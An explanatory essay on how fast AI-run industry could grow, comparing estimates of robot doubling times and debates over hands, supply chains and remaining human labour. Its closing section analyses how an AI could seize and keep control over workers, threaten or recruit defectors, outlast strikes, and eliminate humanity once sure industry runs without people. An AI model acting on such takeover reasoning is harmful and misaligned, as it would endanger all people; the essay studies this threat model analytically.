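Wartime factories could expand only as long as they could find workers. If machines did all the work of making machines, including mining, smelting and construction, that limit would disappear. Each new factory would help build the next, so physical capacity would compound. Davidson and Hadshar call this process the industrial explosion.

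Davidson and Hadshar imagine a set of factories that make parts for one another's machines and can together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The factories could keep multiplying until they ran short of energy or materials. By contrast, directing human workers better might raise output tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

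The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that pace it would roughly triple in a decade, whereas with a doubling time of one year it would grow about a thousandfold. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to run them, though their appendix concludes with "a few years".

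### What American factories could reproduce

The first method compares factories with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of machines and buildings and added $2.6 trillion of value, which is its sales minus the materials and services it bought. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives 2.1 years to produce as much as the factories themselves are worth. (Davidson and Hadshar print billions instead of trillions, and their summary table has the fraction upside down. Private equipment and structures in the whole country are worth about $27 trillion, so trillions must be right.)

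New factories would also start producing during those two years. If all output immediately became new capacity, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in ln 2/0.48 = 1.4 years. Small changes in the assumptions move this a long way:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output becomes new capacity and nothing wears out | 1.4 years |
| 8% of the capital wears out each year | 1.7 years |
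| The same wear, and half of the output goes to consumers | 4.3 years |
| The same wear, no consumption, twice the output per machine | 9 months |
| The same wear, no consumption, four times the output per machine | 4.5 months |

The 8% is illustrative, since equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4%. Davidson and Hadshar reach "roughly 1 year or less" mainly by assuming that AI management would make the doubling two to four times as fast. They also expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace human workers.

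The calculation also treats all output as interchangeable, although a biscuit factory cannot produce lathes. The $5.4 trillion figure excludes the power stations, mines and railways that manufacturers rely on.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three shifts and would be twice as productive as the average person. It would then do $240,000 of work a year, and at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

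They consider this too fast because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. The cost of a factory that lasts ten years is spread over ten years of robots, but if the number of robots has to double in one year, the price of that year's robots has to cover the new factories.

Suppose $20,000 of the robot's $100,000 price covers the factory. If the robots' earnings have to pay for a new factory in T years instead of ten, that share rises to $20,000 × 10/T. In thousands of dollars, a robot then breaks even when 240T = 80 + 200/T, so T is about 1.1 years. Paying for the factory this quickly more than doubles the payback time, even though the factory is only a fifth of the original price. Building factories unusually fast would cost still more. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one or two years for these reasons, then bring it back to about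 a year or less because AI would save on human planning and design.

Other researchers have made similar calculations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives six months, if building factories is not a bottleneck, and notes that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' own earnings allow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives six weeks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes about the same amount of work per robot as Davidson and Hadshar, but a price of only $30,000.

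But payback time does not measure how quickly industry as a whole could double. Binder himself expects a fully automated economy to take about a year to double, because it would also have to reproduce its steelworks, power stations and buildings. In his model, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of that economy's output. The payback calculation also values a robot's work at today's wages, but those wages would fall as robots became common and machines for them to operate became scarce.

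### Do robots lack software or hardware?

All of these estimates assume robots that can do every physical job in industry. Binder thinks an AI able to do every remote job could also control such robots, and that "hardware is not the bottleneck". Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but someone had to program every movement in advance. Human operators began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

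These examples show that a machine can do skilled work under good control, but not how fast it can do it. In many of them a person could not be present, so even a slow machine was useful. Binder attributes the rarity of remote-controlled machines to their still needing a paid operator, but slowness could also explain it. Timing the same people doing factory work by hand and then through a robot would help settle this, but Binder cites no such test.

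Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an essay that predates Binder's, makes the opposite case. Language models learned from an enormous supply of text, but nobody has a comparable record of robots doing physical work. Google once had robot arms practise around the clock, but closed the project. Robots have learned only very simple tasks in simulation, and researchers have to test better learning methods on real robots, which is slow and expensive.

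The essay argues that even with perfect software, robots couldn't do everything people can, partly because their hands are weak and have little sense of touch. Electric motors also produce little turning force for their weight and work badly when very small. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding artificial muscles and new kinds of touch sensor to get around these limits. AI could suggest better designs, but someone would still have to build a prototype and see how the material holds up after a month of hard use.

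One reader replied, much as Byrnes argues, that a very capable AI would learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. If AI comes to learn as quickly as people do, that is a good answer to the point about data, but it leaves the point about motors and sensors unanswered. However, industry does not need robots that can do everything a person can. Binder expects engineers to redesign jobs to suit machines, for example by fixing a tool directly to a robot's arm, though many of these redesigns would need their own prototypes.

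Making humanoid robots in large numbers is also proving difficult. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla had not disclosed any verified production units of its Optimus robot. Elon Musk told analysts that there was "no existing supply chain" for it. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that actuators, which move the joints, make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and that suppliers of many critical components are not yet ready for large-scale production.

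IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* describes supply as less of a concern, because existing suppliers should be able to support even the most optimistic near-term projections. It quotes Melonee Wise, a former robotics executive, who thinks demand is the bigger problem because nobody has found a job that needs several thousand humanoids at one site. Better AI would probably create that demand.

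The two views of supply are compatible if projections are modest. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most components do not limit production. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. Their supply currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. The million robots a month in AI 2027 would need 24 times that supply of reducers.

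### How much of the supply chain the machines must cover

A robot factory that buys its gears, steel and electricity from firms staffed by people can grow only as fast as those firms do. To build more machines without human labor, machines have to make everything they need, including the inputs of their suppliers' suppliers.

Binder measures this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. If the whole economy were a single industry, its fastest possible growth rate would be

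g = (1 − a − d)/k

For each dollar of annual output, a is the value of the materials and services used up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and k is the value of the machines and buildings required. With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.05 for d and 0.75 for k, the growth rate g is 0.6 a year and output doubles in about 14 months. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the equivalent calculation for 398 American industries and finds the mix that can grow fastest. In that mix, machinery's share of output rises from 1% to 17%, and construction's from 5% to 20%.

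He then adds complications one at a time. His growth rates correspond to these doubling times, in years:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories run their present hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
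| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

In a simpler version of the calculation that treats labour as free, sixteen rich countries, including the United States, have doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, so the result does not depend on something peculiar to American industry. The result is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but the agreement is limited evidence because both use American data on the value of capital and assume that machines can do all the work.

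Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly that mix could change. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy production grows more slowly because power stations need so much capital. If people save half of their income and new capital takes six months to become useful, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the next. The one-year doubling time therefore applies to an economy that has already spent several years changing its mix of industries.

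The tables may also hide shortages because they count in dollars and group products together. A simple press and a machine for making advanced chips can both count as machinery, although neither can do the other's job. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that makers could compensate for long lead times by expanding, but he conceded that a larger category could be hiding the problem. The current memory shortage gives the objection some support.

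The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* responds to this kind of worry by arguing that skilled labour accounts for much of the cost of complex equipment, such as a million-dollar MRI scanner. If so, research, design and coordination may limit supply more than physical capacity does, and AI could help with all three. This is plausible for scanners, which hospitals buy in small numbers, but less convincing for memory chips, whose makers already have working designs and still need years to build plants.

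Binder also considers a supply chain that is not fully automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of them. That is a little over four doublings, by which time AI might have learned the last task. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes that freed workers can do whatever remains. They probably can if the task is packing boxes, but only a few thousand people may know how to adjust the machines that print advanced chips, and production would stall much sooner if that were the remaining task.

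### The time to build mines and plants

A new factory produces nothing until it is finished. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simple equation to show how much this matters:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Here r is the growth rate if new capital worked immediately, τ (tau) is the delay before it works, and g is the resulting growth rate. An r of 0.8 a year is close to Binder's figure for factories that run around the clock. The second row of the table shows what would happen if far better management made all capital ten times as productive:

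| Growth rate without delays | Doubling time with no delay | With a six-month delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 a year | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 8 a year | 1 month | 3.5 months | 8 months |

If machines take two years to build, making capital ten times as productive less than triples the growth rate, because construction time limits growth more as machines become more productive.

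Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as current best practice. Epoch AI reports that new robot factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The delay in the equation is shorter than the construction time, since builders install some of the equipment just before the factory opens. AI planning and robots that work at night could shorten it further. But concrete still needs time to harden and furnace linings need time to cure, and a batch of advanced chips currently spends about 90 days in the factory.

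Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if the automated economy also drops offices and other things that only human workers need, uses cheaper equipment, and goes back to some older methods. For example, a 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. He excludes all time spent on permits and waiting lists, so he counts only the three months it takes to make a power transformer, even though buyers currently wait years for one. Excluding waiting lists is reasonable once there are enough transformer factories, but they are a real limit in the first years, while those factories still have to be built.

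Mines are harder to speed up than factories. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production, although exploration, permits and finance account for much of that. Ore quality has also fallen, from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is dispersed through ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, so he does not expect declining copper ore to stop growth.

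Oil would run short sooner, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the reserves. Switching entirely to nuclear power, or to solar power with four hours of battery storage, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to around a year and a half, not counting construction delays. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

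### From years to days

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as robots get cheaper to make. If a robot takes half the resources to build, the same factories can make twice as many, and the stock doubles in half the time. Based on experience curves in other industries, they think each halving of the doubling time would require the number of robots to double between one and five times.

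They then ask how many doublings the Earth has room for. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and needed 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, there could be 10^14 of them, or more than 12,000 per person. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, which leaves about 30 doublings. Starting from a doubling time of one year gives these results:

| Doublings of the robot stock for each halving of the doubling time | Doubling time at the end | Total time for 30 doublings |
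|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years |

The last row is absurd, since nobody can build a humanoid robot in a fraction of a second. Experience curves describe modest ranges of production, so extending them a billionfold is risky. Materials could also run out before energy. At 90 kilograms each, 10^14 robots would weigh 9 trillion tonnes, over ten times the 800 billion tonnes that Binder cites as a minimum for the world's iron ore resources, so their makers would have to get metal from ordinary rock. But building even a hundredth as many robots would take about 23 doublings, and by then the doubling time in the middle case would still have fallen below two days.

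To find a more realistic limit, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so complex things with brains can reproduce that fast. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. However, flies multiply that fast only when they have plenty of food, which other organisms have already made, while a robot industry would have to produce its own inputs.

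Smaller machines might help, because small things are often faster to build. One reader of Binder's series calculated that a self-copying machine shop staffed by people would take about a year to double. He estimated that making everything five times smaller, running it around the clock and making some other changes would cut this to about five weeks. But he acknowledged that ovens, electric motors and heat flow do not speed up in the same way.

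Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation covers only robots, and that another kind of capital could slow the growth of the rest if its cost fell more slowly and nothing could replace it. Suppose each doubling takes a year, with robots accounting for half of the resources needed and power stations for the other half. If robots became free and power stations never got cheaper, the doubling time would fall to six months and stay there, so 30 doublings would take at least 15 years.

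## How many people an AI-run industry would still need

Robots could keep doubling their numbers only if nothing they relied on needed human labour, and so far nearly everything does. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output to zero. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could work on a farm, the combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have then.

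Cotra says a sector reaches "adequacy" once machines can keep it running without people, however badly. A self-sufficient AI would need adequacy in every sector involved in making and running AI, from mining to power generation.

### What an AI would have to do alone

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because people mean different things by "artificial general intelligence". She asks whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

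The AI systems would first need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and to replace whatever wears out. To multiply, they could at first compress their own software so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those savings would run out. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, the AI systems would need substitutes for materials that ran short, protection against solar storms, and ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and much of that would take new science.

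An AI could have all these abilities and still fail the test. If power companies had never replaced their human crews with robots, the AI might lose electricity before it could build any. Cotra doubts that such delays would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because its companies adopt new technology quickly and would already have automated a lot with earlier systems. That seems optimistic for the physical parts of the industry, where a new memory plant takes years to open.

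### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. In their 2026 debate in Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never will.

Lee expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Even if companies made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, total production wouldn't pass 100 million until the fourteenth year or a billion until the seventeenth.

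The first ten years of that growth would produce about 10 million robots, which might be enough by Cotra's estimate of millions of bodies. So the two forecasts differ largely over how many robots an AI needs and whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

Cotra also expects people to do much of the early work. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably beat the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s, and could then use human labour to build itself robots. She thinks these robots might be doing all the work of making more AI within a year or two. Her forecast of such a quick transition therefore assumes that a large human workforce cooperates, at least for a while.

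### Hands and touch

Cotra believes humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, which have to grip an object firmly enough to pick it up without crushing it.

Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case against robot hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues that when computers learned to transcribe speech and label photographs from huge amounts of data, engineers already knew how to record sound and images in a form that preserved what mattered. They have no such tradition of recording touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Tesla and the robot maker Figure were training their humanoids on video, which doesn't record what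 the fingers feel.

Brooks describes a demonstration in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long. This shows that touch helps a great deal. But she did light the match, and a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed all day and night could still be useful. She had also learned the task with normal fingertips, so the demonstration is weak evidence about whether a machine could learn it without touch. When a reader suggested other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he was objecting only to training with ordinary cameras.

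Manufacturers have since added a lot of touch sensing. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) lists a hand with 1,500 touch-sensing points and cites a company's finding that 10,000 hours of data from sensor gloves trained robots better than two million hours of web video. This supports Brooks's point that the right data matters, but it also shows that companies have begun to collect it. Robots may not need anything like 17,000 sensors, since one experiment cut a hand's sensors from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. Makers still use different sensors, so touch data from one hand is hard to reuse on another.

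Robots still fail at simple assembly. *HandsOn* (2026) tested ten control systems in simulation. The best system at opening a latched door succeeded 76% of the time, but the best at inserting a peg, a different system, succeeded only 14% of the time. All ten scored zero at lining up blocks. Simulated hands don't wear out, so these failures probably have more to do with control than with hardware, which fits Cotra's diagnosis. Promotional videos are a worse guide because they may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026).

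### Repair and the slow spread of robots

Lee worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heal when cut, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would cost too much to maintain.

Industry reports suggest he has a point. Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026) quotes a robot company that said the hands it bought broke after lifting 5-kilogram objects about 50 times. The hands' maker called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. An engineer at the warehouse robot company Geek+ gave more typical figures. A warehouse robot grasps objects 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, and leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, or one to two months. Pei cautions that such ratings don't show how often a hand needs replacing, because the test loads may differ from real ones.

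If a robot hand did last only a month, replacing it might still be affordable. Simple hands sell for about $930, so a robot that wore out one a month would need about $11,000 worth a year, much less than an American worker's pay. But a million such robots would need 12 million new hands a year, about 170 times the number that market trackers expected China to sell in 2026. Each new hand would also need motors, gears and a person or machine to fit it. If hands lasted ten times as long, all of these needs would fall to a tenth.

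Geek+ has made its robot's hand more durable by giving it only three fingers. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers have not yet shown that many-fingered hands can do factory work reliably at a competitive cost.

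Lee's other examples are robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless cars could handle about 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build more and get permission to use them.

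Cotra answers that software was the main obstacle for driverless cars, and that much better AI would therefore remove most of that delay. This is more convincing for Waymo's first ten years than for its expansion or for Starship, whose machines already worked. On the other hand, an AI company short of chips would pay far more for a robot that helped make them than customers pay to have a sandwich carried across a campus.

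### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. An AI that had never learned these things would face the same problem.

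Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this work before then, because automating it would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. Lee was unsure it would be profitable, since replacing a plant's staff would save their salaries but might not produce chips any faster. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answered that the larger gain would come from opening more plants, which currently need trained people who are hard to find.

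Some companies already pay to record what workers do. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a San Francisco startup, Asimov, that has people wear sensors at work and sometimes offers to cover an employee's entire salary. The sensors record only faults that happen while someone is wearing them. If a machine develops a certain fault once in ten years, a plant with five such machines may have it every two years, but a company that recorded a thousand machines would capture it about 100 times a year. An AI could therefore learn rare repairs fairly quickly if rival chip makers pooled their recordings, but they have strong reasons not to.

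In Lee's thought experiment, everyone also disappears without warning. An AI with time to prepare could hire the experts, question them and watch them work, so tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle for an AI that has to survive without people than for one that can still use them.

### Routes around humanoid robots

Factories could automate a great deal without humanoid robots. Lee expects specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to the floor, to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, while a person brings the parts and fixes breakdowns. He thinks this arrangement could last a long time, because a humanoid that did the last few per cent would cost more than the person. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress towards self-sufficiency.

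She also thinks an AI might skip today's kinds of robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, with people and robots doing the laboratory work. Lee does not rule this out, but he expects the new technology to take decades if useful machines have to work more like living bodies. He compares the human body to a bird, which can land on a branch and uses little energy in ways that aeroplane engineers cannot copy. The disagreement depends on how many experiments a molecular design needs.

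### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which people doing unskilled work wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. She first imagined a thousand people, then clarified that she meant thousands working alongside millions of robots, as in an almost fully automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society through people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thought this would take tens of millions of people, and he did not believe thousands would be enough even with the robots.

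His reason is that the remaining jobs would be scattered. People would still have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and do the 1% of a miner's work that a robot could not. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine.

Suppose robots leave only enough work for 5,000 full-time employees. If all of it is in one place, 5,000 people can do it. But keeping one person on duty at a site around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, however little there is to do. The total then depends on the number of sites and on how many of them one person can cover:

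| Number of sites | One person on duty at every site | One person on duty for every 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 420,000 people | 8,400 people |
| 10 million | 42 million people | 840,000 people |

The same small amount of work could therefore require either Cotra's thousands of people or Lee's tens of millions. One person can cover 50 sites only if most of them can wait for help. A smelter with a month's supply of ore can keep running while someone travels to the mine to clear a blocked conveyor, but a failed power line may stop a data centre at once. An AI could let sites wait longer by storing more materials and installing spare machines. It could also run fewer sites if it stopped making things that only people need.

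The person covering 50 sites would also have to repair unfamiliar equipment, and instructions through an earpiece would help much more with some repairs than with others.

Neither Cotra nor Lee has counted the sites. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

### Control, refusal and survival

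The number of people an AI-run industry would still need matters differently depending on whether an AI is trying to gain control while people still work, keep control after they refuse to work, or survive without them.

An AI could gain control while relying almost entirely on hired labour. The crew of a power station would only have to keep coming to work for their usual wages, without supporting the AI or even knowing about its plans. Needing tens of millions of people is not much of an obstacle, because employers already pay them to do these jobs. Cotra thinks AI systems might even take over the world and hold it firmly while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

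An AI would find it harder to keep control if the people it still needed stopped cooperating. If it needed ten million workers, it could not easily replace or guard them all, but if it needed only a thousand, it could look for that many willing defectors or threaten that many people. This is why Cotra considers the number so important. The workers' skills also matter, because a few hundred people who were the only ones able to repair lithography machines might have more bargaining power than a million who moved boxes.

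If workers refused to cooperate, a loss of electricity would stop the AI immediately, but it could run for years without new chips. To outlast a strike, it might therefore need only a stock of spare parts and the power crews, a much smaller workforce than the one that sustains the industry today. Cutting the power would also hurt the strikers, because the same grid supplies their homes and hospitals. Occupying armies have kept mines and railways running with workers who hated them, although strikes and sabotage reduced output. Lee hopes that people would not put up with an AI's orders through an earpiece, but that would depend on whether they could organise and on what the AI offered or threatened.

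An AI that killed everyone could not hire people afterwards, but people could have helped it beforehand by building robots, filling warehouses and teaching it their trades. It would also inherit the world's chips, vehicles and machine tools, so it would not need a growing industry immediately. It would have to keep the power on, and then learn to make new chips before the old ones failed. It would need to be confident that it could do both before killing everyone, because failing at either would destroy it too.

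An AI would find it hard to be confident that industry could run without people. Cotra expects a period in which AI and robots do most of the work but nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining people are. An AI could test this by removing the staff from one plant at a time, but each plant would still be getting parts and repairs from others that had people. Testing the whole system would require removing everyone at once, and if the test failed, nobody would be left to restart it.
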